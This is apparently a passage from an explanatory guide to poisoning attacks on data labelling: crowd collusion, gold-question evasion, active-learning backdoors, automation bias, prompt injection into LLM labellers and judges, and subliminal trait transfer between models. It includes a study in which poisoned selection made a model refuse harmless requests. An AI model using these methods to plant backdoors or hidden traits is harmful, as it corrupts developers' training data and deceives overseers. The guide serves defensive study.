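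Dawid-Skene, which estimates each worker's accuracy, was one of the most robust methods against workers who lied about everything. But when workers lied only about a chosen 10% or 20% of the dataset, Dawid-Skene and a similar method were the worst at protecting those items. Overall accuracy rose as more attackers joined, because the attackers labelled everything else correctly. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would have thought the workforce was improving. A neural network that does not explicitly estimate each worker's accuracy was more robust against these targeted lies. Collecting more labels per item also generally helped.

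In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (2023), Chen, Yang and colleagues studied an attacker who does not know the aggregation method but can choose which items to label. The attacker does best by choosing items on which honest workers disagree, since one or two extra votes can change the result. In a test on four datasets, the attacker controlled at most five workers and could see the honest labels for only 30% of the items. The attack overturned between 0.16% and 1.84% of the labels that had been correct, compared with between 0.04% and 0.31% for Miao and colleagues' attack in the same test.

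Flipping 1.84% of the labels may not be enough for a backdoor, even though FLIP usually worked with only 1% flipped. FLIP needs particular labels flipped, whereas Chen and colleagues' attacker flips whichever are easiest to overturn. To use FLIP against a panel of annotators, an attacker would have to win votes on items where the honest annotators may all agree.

### Limiting the damage to numerical ratings

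Annotators also give numerical ratings, such as a score for how helpful a reply is. An average is easier to distort than a majority vote, because one extreme rating can shift it a long way. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on methods that give more weight to workers who usually agree with the rest. One of its datasets has 700 documents, each rated for sentiment by ten workers on a scale from −100 to 100. With 10% of workers malicious, the reported average error rose to 93.69. The paper's formulas square the errors, so the typical error was probably about 10 points.

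Fang and colleagues propose two defences. One removes workers who have an unusually strong influence on the results. The other splits each item's workers into groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of those averages.

Suppose eight workers rate a document 10 and one malicious worker rates it 100. With equal weights, the plain average is 20. If the workers are split into three groups of three, the group averages are 10, 10 and 40, and their median is 10. If a second malicious worker in a different group also rates the document 100, the averages become 10, 40 and 40, and the median rises to 40. Grouping therefore protects an item only while most of its groups are free of attackers. Both defences substantially reduced the errors in the researchers' tests.

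### Gold questions

Gold questions don't depend on what the other annotators answer, so collusion over the votes cannot outvote them. But they are a weak test for rare lies. Suppose an annotator lies about 3% of items, chosen at random, and labels the rest correctly. The chance of answering 20 gold questions without a mistake is:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54, or 54%

Catching this annotator with a probability of 95% would take 99 gold questions. Both figures assume that the annotator lies at random, whether a question is gold or ordinary, and that a single wrong answer is enough to fail.

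A real test cannot be that strict, because an honest inspector with a 10% error rate would pass it only 12% of the time. A more typical pass mark is 70%, which was the default on Figure Eight, a large crowdsourcing platform (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*). On a 20-question test with that pass mark, the honest inspector passes 99.8% of the time. An inspector who makes honest errors at the same rate but also lies about 3% of gears passes 99.1% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes them.

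If the lies concern only one type of gear, the test can detect them only if the gold questions include that type. Sally could add gold questions about the defects that would do the most harm if an inspector missed them. She should write these herself, because questions that a supplier writes offer little protection against that supplier.

Annotators can also learn to recognise gold questions. Correct answers from experts are expensive, so the set is usually small and the same questions reach many people. Workers who share what they have seen can spot the repeated ones. Checco and colleagues simulated this using the records of a real job, in which 230 workers had given 76,183 answers and 4.3% of the questions were gold. If the workers had answered only the suspected gold questions carefully, they would have saved about half their time and stayed above the 70% pass mark. This assumed that every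 worker took part, and the saving would have been negligible if only 10% had.

The researchers then ran a live experiment with 244 workers, some of whom saw labels pointing out the gold questions. When the labels were reliable, these workers spent longer on the gold questions but did not neglect the others. Their average accuracy was 87.3%, against 79.4% for workers without the labels. So ordinary workers don't necessarily cheat when they can recognise a test, but a saboteur could use the same information to decide when to answer honestly.

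One remedy is a larger set of gold questions, but Checco and colleagues estimated that increasing the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of labelling. Showing the least-used gold questions first made no significant difference. Generating a new gold question each time would work better if the questions differed enough, but designing them also costs money.

Chen and colleagues' attackers did not need to recognise gold questions because they labelled most items correctly. Across four datasets, they averaged 74% to 91% on tests of ten gold questions, while honest workers averaged 79% to 84%. The attackers scored higher than the honest workers on two datasets and lower on the other two, so a minimum score would not have reliably separated the two groups.

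### Who is using the account?

Every check so far relies on each account being used by only one person. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes a black market in accounts for AI training work. Labelling suppliers set pay by country, so an account registered in Europe or the United States can earn far more than one registered in Kenya or India. Sellers on Facebook and WhatsApp offer accounts that have already passed an identity check, often with Outlier, a subsidiary of the labelling supplier Scale AI. The buyer hides their location with a residential proxy, which routes internet traffic through a home connection in the country where the account is registered. Other account owners keep their accounts, let someone else do the work and split the pay. A worker in Kenya told the reporters that the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%.

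The reporters tried to buy an Outlier account. They paid $70 and then another $30, but the seller handed nothing over and demanded $50 more. Another dealer told them he obtained ten false accounts a day, and a man who managed a team of workers in Kenya complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. These claims come from people with something to sell, so they are a poor guide to the size of the market, though the complaint about blocked accounts suggests that Outlier catches some fraud. AlgorithmWatch asked whether Outlier could be certain that the people who signed up were doing the work, and received a general statement about identity checks and fraud detection but no direct answer.

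A market like this undermines the independence that majority voting requires. If one person runs 40 accounts, several of the inspectors who judge Sally's gear may be the same person. Checking identity documents at sign-up does not show who is using the account a month later. Regular face scans would make account sharing harder, but would require the supplier to store biometric data about its workers.

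Platforms can also look for fake accounts by comparing IP addresses, or by grouping workers whose answers are suspiciously alike. Comparing addresses is less useful when every account has its own residential proxy. Grouping workers by their answers works best if the accounts make the same mistakes on items with known answers, since honest, skilled workers will also agree.

Reputation scores don't solve the problem either, because whoever takes over an account also takes over its record. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two crowdsourcing platforms, Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and accepted only US-based workers with approval rates above 98%. Even with that filter, 40.8% of the 49 participants on Mechanical Turk had closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordination, compared with none of the 50 on Prolific. If one group controlled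 all 20 of those Mechanical Turk accounts, it would have a majority on about a third of randomly chosen panels of five.

### Annotators who hand the work to a chatbot

An annotator may own the account and still have a chatbot do the labelling. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) reports that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on average, on 6,183 tweets and news articles. It cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker. An annotator paid per label can therefore save time by pasting the items into a chatbot, and may also score better on the gold questions.

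Estimates of how many people do this vary enormously:

| Study | People and task | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023 | Mechanical Turk workers who summarised texts | 33–46% used a language model |
| *A Penny for Your Prompts*, July 2026 | 49 Mechanical Turk survey participants | 83.7% flagged as using one |
| *A Penny for Your Prompts*, July 2026 | 50 Prolific survey participants | 8% flagged as using one |

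In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) based their estimate on keystrokes and software that recognises machine-written text. They warned that the estimate might not apply to tasks where a chatbot is less useful. The 2026 samples are small and the participants were answering a survey, but the gap between 8% and 83.7% is too large to be chance, so it matters where a developer recruits annotators.

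The largest and newest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), looked at workers' actual chatbot use. It surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with records of 712,930 tasks they had submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. AI help was rare and highly concentrated, but clients routinely approved work that included it. The workers donated their histories, which cover only ChatGPT, so the matching could miss the use of other chatbots. The results may also not apply to Mechanical Turk, because they come from Prolific, which the researchers describe as one of the highest-quality platforms.

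Chatbot labels may be more accurate individually but still make a majority vote less reliable, because annotators who use the same chatbot tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the chatbot and each person are wrong about 10% of items, and the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question. If two of five annotators use it, the majority is wrong about 2.8% of items instead of 0.9%. If three use it, the majority answer is always the chatbot's, which is wrong 10% of the time. Dawid-Skene may make this worse by rating the three as highly accurate because they agree with one another. Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers were more consistent with one another than those of crowd workers or trained annotators.

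### Fraud for pay and sabotage

The people in AlgorithmWatch's investigation wanted wages and had a reason to label well. One worker in Kenya explained that poor work gets accounts suspended. The investigation documents fraud for pay but no case of someone planting false labels to harm a model. However, it is weak evidence of how often sabotage happens, because it did not examine the labels, and a careful saboteur's labels would look like ordinary mistakes.

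Experiments offer some evidence about whether annotators would help with an attack. In *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (2014), Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar ran studies with 1,140 Mechanical Turk workers and concluded that attacks by individual workers and by groups were feasible. In *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (2015), the same researchers hired workers through one task to attack another, and about a third were willing to help. But the workers may not have seen the harm, and agreeing to a single odd request is much easier than submitting false labels for weeks.

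*The Design and Development of a Game to Study Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) describes a game in which players, including 68 Mechanical Turk workers, uploaded their own pictures of trigger objects to see how poisoned image classifiers would respond. The classifiers were already poisoned, so the game shows how people explore a backdoor rather than whether they could plant one by mislabelling images.

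*Man vs. Machine* studied workers paid to run malicious campaigns on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Software identified them with 95–99% accuracy, but they could evade it by making simple changes to their behaviour. These workers posted publicly, which gave the software plenty of data to examine. A bribed annotator may be harder to detect, because the only evidence may be a few wrong labels, submitted under a real name from an account with a good record.

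## Can an attacker influence which items annotators are asked to label?

An outsider can change what a model learns by influencing which items annotators label. Active learning sends the highest-ranked unlabelled items to annotators, so anyone who can add items to the pool can try to craft some that rank highly. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted images that made up 0.5% of a pool, and these filled nearly half of the first batch chosen for labelling. Honest, accurate annotators do not prevent this attack, because the attacker wants them to label the planted items correctly.

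### How the ranking rules work

*Active Learning* (2014), a set of lecture slides, gives formulas for the three most common acquisition functions. For an item x, let y₁ be the most probable label and y₂ the second most probable:

- **Least confidence** = 1 − P(y₁|x). The highest score comes first.
- **Margin** = P(y₁|x) − P(y₂|x). The lowest score comes first.
- **Entropy** = −Σ P(y|x) ln P(y|x), summed over all the labels. The highest score comes first.

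The next table applies them to four of Sally's photographs. A and B have the same probabilities as in the earlier example of interactive labelling, C is an easy case, and D is a photograph that an attacker has altered until the three probabilities are almost equal.

| Photograph | Scratch | Dent | Sound | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
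| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| D (planted) | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 1.10 |

All three rules rank D first. They use only the probabilities, so they cannot distinguish a gear that is hard to judge from one that somebody has altered to look that way.

### 250 planted photographs in a pool of 50,000

Suppose Sally's pool has grown to 50,000 photographs, an outsider planted 250 of them, and her inspector has time to label 500. If she picks the 500 at random, the expected number of planted ones is:

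500 × 250 / 50,000 = 2.5

If the inspector picks photographs by uncertainty and the planted ones rank first, she labels all 250, and they make up half of the new training data. To get that share through random selection, the attacker would have to plant as many photographs as there are honest ones.

Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, measure this effect with an enrichment factor, which is the planted share of the selected items divided by the planted share of the pool. For Sally it is:

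(250 / 500) / (250 / 50,000) = 100

The factor cannot exceed the size of the pool divided by the number of items selected, which here is also 100. So the more labelling effort active learning saves, the more an attacker can concentrate the planted items.

### Planting items on the decision boundary

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) described an early attack that influences which items annotators are asked to label in *Adversarial Active Learning*. A team led by a different Miller (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017) objected in *Adversarial Learning* that the attack relied on annotators making mistakes and on the attacker knowing the true distribution of the data. They showed that a similar attack works when every label is correct.

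The model was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight boundary and is least certain about the items closest to it. In each round the attacker moved copies of all the known items onto the boundary, estimated how much each would improve the model, and planted the one that would improve it least. This attacker still has to know the labelled data, the unlabelled pool and the current boundary.

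When the model selected items purely by uncertainty, it picked the planted one every time. In a simple test with two clouds of points, the attack lowered accuracy for the first 15 labels. Accuracy then recovered, because correctly labelled points help the model once its boundary is nearly right. The attack delayed learning for much longer when the model had to tell handwritten fives from sixes. A classifier supplied the labels in that test. A human annotator might have objected, since some of the planted images looked like a five and a six printed on top of each other.

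### Planted images that people label correctly

Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021), in *Double-Cross Attacks*, studied an outsider who cannot see inside the model but can send it images and read its answers. In Sally's factory, the attack would work like this:

1. The attacker adds the same faint pattern to many photographs of sound gears. The pattern makes the model uncertain, so the photographs go to the inspector.
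2. The inspector correctly labels them "sound".
3. Sally retrains the model, which learns to associate the pattern with "sound".
4. The attacker adds a stronger version of the pattern to a photograph of a cracked gear, and the model passes it.

The attacker trains a neural network to generate the pattern, using up to about 520,000 queries to the victim's model and penalising patterns that are too visible or that leave the model too confident. In the easier version of the attack, the model returns its probabilities and the attacker knows the selection rule. In the harder version, the model returns only a label and the attacker does not know the rule, so the attacker looks for patterns that make the model answer wrongly, since a wrong answer often means low confidence.

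In the ImageNet tests, the planted images made up less than 0.1% of the training data. The strongest attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The harder version averaged 67.7% on CIFAR-10 and 48.1% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

In June 2020 the researchers also tested the attack on a commercial service by connecting their own model to Amazon SageMaker, which sends uncertain items to human workers on Mechanical Turk. Every patterned image they tried passed the service's default selection rule. They had three workers label each of 1,000 images, 210 of which contained the pattern. The workers gave 98.1% of the patterned images the label the attacker wanted and labelled 99.1% of the clean images correctly. The other four patterned images came back as "unsure". The attacker wanted correct labels, such as "Rottweiler" for a picture of a Rottweiler, so no worker was tricked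 into a wrong answer.

This shows that ordinary annotators following standard instructions are unlikely to stop the attack. They may have noticed the pattern, which is visible when someone zooms in, but the researchers asked them what was in each picture, not whether it looked altered. The SageMaker test came closest of these experiments to a deployed system, and none of the studies reports a real attack on active learning.

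### Making a backdoor look uncertain

ALA, a method from Zhi and colleagues, plants a backdoor in much the same way, but the attacker has a copy of the model's parameters and can calculate exactly how uncertain the model will be about each image. The attacker picks images of the target class with high uncertainty, makes 100 variants of each with small changes such as noise or blur, adds a striped trigger, and keeps the variant with the highest entropy. Repeating this up to 15 times raises the entropy further.

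The victim is a trained model adapting to new, distorted images over ten rounds, selecting 1% of the pool for labelling in each. When the attacker plants 0.5% of the pool, the first round has the same proportions as Sally's example, so the third column of the next table gives the results in terms of her 250 photographs. The figures are for CIFAR-10 after 15 repetitions.

| Selection rule | Planted images chosen in round one | Out of Sally's 250 (about) | Attack success after ten rounds | Accuracy on clean new images |
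|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8% | 2 | 16.4% | 57.8% |
| Margin | 32.4% | 81 | 30.0% | 57.2% |
| Entropy | 89.4% | 224 | 43.7% | 55.2% |
| Least confidence | 95.8% | 240 | 48.2% | 56.6% |

The paper's headline success rate of up to 94% comes from SVHN with 1% of the pool planted. The same attack succeeded 84.4% of the time under random selection, so most of that success came from the trigger itself. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence that selection matters, since the success rate roughly tripled. The choice of trigger also matters a great deal, and a second type had no effect on SVHN.

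The margin rule selected fewer planted images, probably because the attacker had optimised them for entropy. An image can have higher entropy than another and still have a wider gap between its top two labels, as photographs A and B show. Using the margin rule would not protect Sally for long, because an attacker can optimise for the margin instead, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues did.

ALA's main limitation is that the attacker needs the victim model's parameters. When Zhi and colleagues crafted the images on a model with a different design or a different random starting point, the attack did no better than under random selection. An insider could have the parameters, and so could anyone else if the developer has published the model.

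The experiments do not show whether annotators would notice the stripes, because the labels came from the dataset. The researchers describe the stripes as invisible to people, but the stripes change pixel values by up to 50, about a fifth of the usual range of 0 to 255, so an attentive annotator might well see them.

### Knowing only the public part of a model

Developers with few labels often train only a small classifier on features from a public pretrained network. Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, attacked this setup knowing only the public network, not the classifier or the rule that selects items to label.

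For each image x, the attacker looks for a small change δ that minimises:

‖f(x + δ) − μ‖ + β‖δ‖

Here f is the public network, μ is one fixed list of features (all zeros in the experiments), and β controls how strongly the attacker avoids visible changes. The planted images all end up with almost identical features, although they show different things, such as birds, horses and dogs. The annotator labels each one correctly, so the classifier receives many different labels for nearly the same features. It remains uncertain about the planted images and keeps selecting more of them.

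Müller and Böttinger planted 500 images among about eight times as many clean ones from STL-10, a set of photographs. A classifier with one layer used all 500 of its label requests on planted images, and its accuracy was 34.7%, compared with 86.2% without the attack. A classifier with two layers picked 430 of the planted images and still reached 70.0%, so the damage depends heavily on the classifier. Making each planted image took about two minutes on an ordinary processor. The altered photographs look very similar to the originals, but Müller and Böttinger did not test them on annotators.

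Training the public network together with the classifier stopped the attack completely, but this takes more computing power and more labels than a developer has at the start. On a small dataset, the network may also memorise the examples.

### Selection without annotators

Developers of language models also use software to select fine-tuning data, often from records written by outside suppliers. Ren and colleagues showed that a dishonest supplier can exploit this by writing several harmful versions of each record, scoring them with a copy of the selection software, and submitting the highest-scoring version.

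With one selection method, records that teach a model to refuse harmless requests had an enrichment factor of 6.1 when the supplier optimised them and 1.2 when it did not. With the optimised records, the resulting model refused 94% of harmless test requests, up from zero. A second method did not favour these records, but it did favour records containing insecure code, by a factor of 6.7. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by finding one safe selection method.

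### Does mixing in other selection rules help?

Miller and colleagues proposed choosing each item by uncertainty with probability 1 − p and by another rule with probability p. The other rule can be random selection or picking the item expected to improve the model most. They tried values of p from 0.25 to 0.75 and found that higher values improved accuracy under attack and made little difference otherwise. Purely random selection also withstood the attack but produced less accurate models when there was no attacker.

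These results are encouraging, but the attacker did not adapt to the defence. The attacker planted the items expected to help the model least, so a rule that selects the most helpful items was bound to avoid them. The rule also takes a lot of computation, because it updates the model separately for each possible label of each candidate. This is manageable with the experiment's 190 candidates but slow with Sally's 50,000.

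Random selection is cheaper to add, but a modest amount may not help. Suppose Sally chooses part of her batch of 500 at random and the rest by uncertainty, and the 250 planted photographs still rank first:

| Share chosen at random | Planted photographs labelled (about) | Honest photographs chosen by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 250 |
| 50% | 250 | 0 |
| 75% | 126 | 0 |
| 90% | 52 | 0 |
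| 100% | 2 or 3 | 0 |

At 50%, the planted photographs take every place that Sally reserved for difficult items, so she gets no benefit from active learning and the attacker loses nothing. Random selection limits the damage only when she fills fewer places by uncertainty than there are planted photographs.

How much accuracy Sally would lose by choosing every item at random depends on her data. In Zhi and colleagues' tests, random selection was slightly more accurate than entropy on CIFAR-10, but about two to three points less accurate on a set of clothing pictures. Sally should therefore measure how much labelling active learning saves her before she accepts the risk. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) also shows that, with the strongest guarantees against poisoning, active learning can save a substantial number of labels only when the corrupted share of the data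 is small.

### Diversity, screening and trusted sources

A diversity rule spreads the selected items over different kinds of image. It should work well against Müller and Böttinger's attack, because their planted images all have nearly the same features and the rule would pick only a few of them. An attacker who knew about the rule could plant images with more varied features. The rule would also use some of Sally's 500 labels on photographs the model already handles well. None of these studies tested such a rule, and Zhi and colleagues expect that attackers could adapt to it.

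Screening for outliers conflicts with the purpose of active learning because, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out, the unusual items a screen would remove are often the ones a model most needs to learn from. If Sally's factory introduced a new gear, a strict screen might discard every photograph of it. An informed attacker can also get around a screen. Müller and Böttinger use all-zero features, which a screen could catch because they are very rare in clean data. They note that an attacker could aim for the average features instead, although this works less well.

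Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested one defence against an attacker who adjusted to it. They trained the victim model to ignore small changes to images, then searched for settings that would make their attack work again. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 15.5% to 23.2%, compared with an average of 67.7% against ordinary training. This defence needs no extra labels, but it reduced the model's normal accuracy from 95% to 90%.

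Ren and colleagues also report that their defence still works against an attacker who knows about it. The defence first checks for suppliers whose records the software selects far more often than chance would explain. It then keeps only records that two very different selection methods both rank highly. On a language model with 32 billion parameters, this reduced the enrichment factor from 6.7 to zero for insecure code and from 3.6 to 0.7 for false facts, without making the model less capable.

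Sally could adapt the first step by recording where each photograph came from. If one source supplied 250 of her 50,000 photographs, the chance of ten or more of them appearing in a random batch of 500 is about 0.03%. A source that reached this number under active learning would be worth checking. There might be a harmless explanation, because photographs from a new camera could also be hard for the model to classify. An attacker could also avoid detection by spreading the planted photographs over many sources.

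The simplest precaution is to accept unlabelled items only from trusted sources. This requires no extra labels, but it may leave out the unfamiliar cases that active learning is supposed to find. Developers often accept items from untrusted sources instead. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) observes that unlabelled data gets less review than labelled data because developers use it to avoid that work. Carlini studied models that learn directly from unlabelled items alongside a few labelled ones, and could manipulate them by planting 0.1% of the data.

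A trusted source offers no protection if someone can alter items after the model selects them. In *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, Mendez (2025) found that adding triggers to images already selected for labelling consistently worked better than adding them to the pool beforehand. Few outsiders have that access, but a labelling supplier or an intruder in the labelling software does.

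## What goes wrong when a model suggests the labels?

A model that suggests labels can affect the whole dataset, whereas an annotator can mislabel only the items in one queue. People usually check the suggestions, but experiments show that they accept many wrong ones. Checking also does little to reduce some other risks of using a model. Text in an item can steer the model that labels it, a model can pass on hidden traits through the data it writes or scores, and an annotator may be able to copy the model by collecting its suggestions.

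### How models help annotators

Model assistance takes several forms:

- **Pre-labelled text.** A model marks the names in a document or suggests its topic, and the annotator corrects the result.
- **Click-based outlines.** The annotator clicks on a scratch and the model draws an outline around it. In their OneLabeler paper, Zhang and colleagues also mention Fluid Annotation, a tool that proposes overlapping segments for the annotator to work from.
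- **Video tracking.** The annotator outlines a gear in one frame and software follows it through the rest, so one bad outline can spoil hundreds of frames. (The next section covers a security flaw in the tracking functions of CVAT, a labelling tool.)
- **Labelling by a language model alone.** People check only a sample of the results.

*DALL* (2026), a paper on a labelling system, observes that people increasingly check labels from language models instead of writing their own. It also cites evidence that these models are not always the best labellers, since small models trained by active learning on a few expert labels soon outperformed GPT-3.5.

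### People follow suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, annotators tagged 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Five people tagged each excerpt, and the researchers kept a tag if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without suggestions, while others saw tags that GPT-4 had suggested.

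Annotators who worked alone chose 40% of GPT-4's tags, while the groups that saw the tags chose 81–87% of them, even when told the tags came from an AI. The use of one tag, for people who based their decisions on data, rose from 4 excerpts to 19. Annotators also took longer with the suggestions, spending 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, though the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions.

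A developer who tested GPT-4 on the assisted labels would have overestimated its performance. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

These tags are matters of judgement, so some annotators may have had good reason to follow GPT-4. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with right answers, asking 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from ten tables in company reports. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions and planted errors in some. Participants caught 82% of the typing errors and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the written rules about what to count. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference. People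 who distrusted AI were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct suggestions.

Everyone in this study worked with suggestions, so it can't show how many errors they would have made without them. They may have missed the rule errors simply because the rules were hard.

Medical studies suggest that expertise helps, but not always enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI findings, some of which were false alarms.

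| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, and the rate when the suggestion was wrong | False-alarm brain scans rated unremarkable without AI, and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7%, falling to 19.8% | 63.3%, falling to 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3%, falling to 24.8% | 60.0%, falling to 46.7% |
| High | 82.3%, falling to 45.5% | 63.3%, no change |

The brain-scan figures are rough, because each comes from only 30 readings.

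Good suggestions can also improve labels. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, 17 clinical research staff searched patients' notes for side effects with and without AI help, in random order. AI help reduced the median time from 428 to 242 seconds and made the labels more accurate. Developers therefore have good reason to use pre-labels, provided the model that makes them is accurate and nobody has tampered with it.

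### Why more reviewers may not help

Reviewers who see the same suggestion, like annotators who use the same chatbot, tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, annotators corrected AI outlines on 16 images of the eye. They agreed with each other much more closely than annotators who worked by hand, and 90% of the lesions in their final labels came directly from the AI. The researchers attribute this agreement to the quality of the outlines, but the annotators would have agreed just as closely if they had all accepted the same mistakes.

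Majority voting on a pre-label helps when most people would notice a mistake, but does worse than a single review when most would miss it. In Beck and colleagues' study, people accepted 18% of the typing errors and 69% of the rule errors. If five inspectors each judged the same pre-label independently and accepted errors at those rates, a majority would accept about 4% of the typing errors and 82% of the rule errors.

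An attacker who tampers with the suggesting model would choose mistakes that people tend to miss. Someone using FLIP would have to win the annotators' vote on each chosen image, but a tampered model can show every annotator the same false label, and can do so only for the type of gear the attacker cares about. None of these experiments involved a tampered model, but a reviewer sees the same wrong suggestion whether the error is accidental or deliberate.

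### Instructions hidden in the item

A language model receives its instructions and the item to be labelled as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text into the item that the model treats as an instruction. A website owner who alters an item may therefore also control the label a language model gives it, without any access to the labelling process.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested this on six industrial document tasks, and 1,953 of 3,000 attempts (65.1%) succeeded. The success rate was 70.4% for quality-control inspection, 64.0% for classifying chemical hazards and 59.0% for customs classification. Attempts to make the model report false information succeeded most often, at 74% to 97% depending on the task.

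Developers also use language models as judges, which score or compare replies in place of human annotators. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on such judges, reports success rates of 89–99% for attacks optimised by software in one study and up to 73.8% in another. In a comparison of 15 attacks on 12 models, changing only the wording of the developer's prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

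*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) appears to describe the experiment behind the 73.8% figure. It also reports that attacks transferred between open models 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, so an attacker may succeed without knowing which model does the labelling.

Spot checks may not reveal the attack. Suppose an outsider plants 250 documents among 50,000, a language model labels them all, and 64% of the injections work, producing 160 false labels. If people check a random 1,000 documents (2%), they will see about three of the false labels and could easily dismiss them as ordinary mistakes.

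### Traits that no reviewer can see

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment, which had three steps:

1. The researchers told a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers.
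2. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers.

The student then came to prefer owls too. The effect also occurred with code and written reasoning, but mainly when the teacher and student started as the same model.

Blank and colleagues propose an explanation. While a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers measured how much an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts these activations on average:

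v = average of [h(trait instruction + prompt) − h(neutral instruction + prompt)]

Adding a vector v to a model's activations makes the model behave much as if it had been instructed to show a particular trait. Student models trained on numbers written by a teacher model with that trait developed a shift in a similar direction. When researchers removed v from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. Different models represent the same idea with different directions, which would explain why traits rarely pass between them.

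Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and usually weakened or disappeared when the standing instructions differed between training and testing. They did not find it in Llama 3.1.

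*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrects part of this account. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher model, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest LoRA add-on. But LoRA is not the only cause, because the effect also grew with more data and with penalties that hold a model close to its starting point. Full fine-tuning needed vastly more data to pass on the trait. Calling the effect an artefact is therefore too dismissive, especially since LoRA is a standard method.

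A simple preference for an animal also transfers more easily than a complicated belief. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher's preference came from an instruction, and none of the claim that AI is superior to humans. However, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have transferred backdoors this way.

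All of these teachers wrote the training data, but a model annotator may only choose between items that something else wrote. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether choices are enough. A neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and a judge told to love a certain animal scored each one:

score = log P(sequence | biased instruction) − log P(sequence | neutral instruction)

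The sequences with the highest and lowest scores became the preferred and rejected replies. After the student was trained on these pairs, its preference moved towards the animal the judge favoured, clearly for cats and lions but less so for pandas. The method requires the judge's exact probabilities and subtracts the neutral score to isolate the bias. An ordinary judge that only names the better reply would probably give a weaker signal.

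Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to normal practice by using the judge's full score as the reward, without subtracting anything. They found small but reliable shifts in 17 of 48 set-ups. They explain that a shift of 0.035 on their measure changes the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, which need not change the answer a user sees. With judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, however, some undesirable tendencies appeared in the student's answers.

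A person who checks the numbers or choices one by one would see nothing wrong in any of these experiments. For now, the risk looks greatest for a developer who uses a model to write large amounts of training data for another copy of the same model.

### Copying the model through its suggestions

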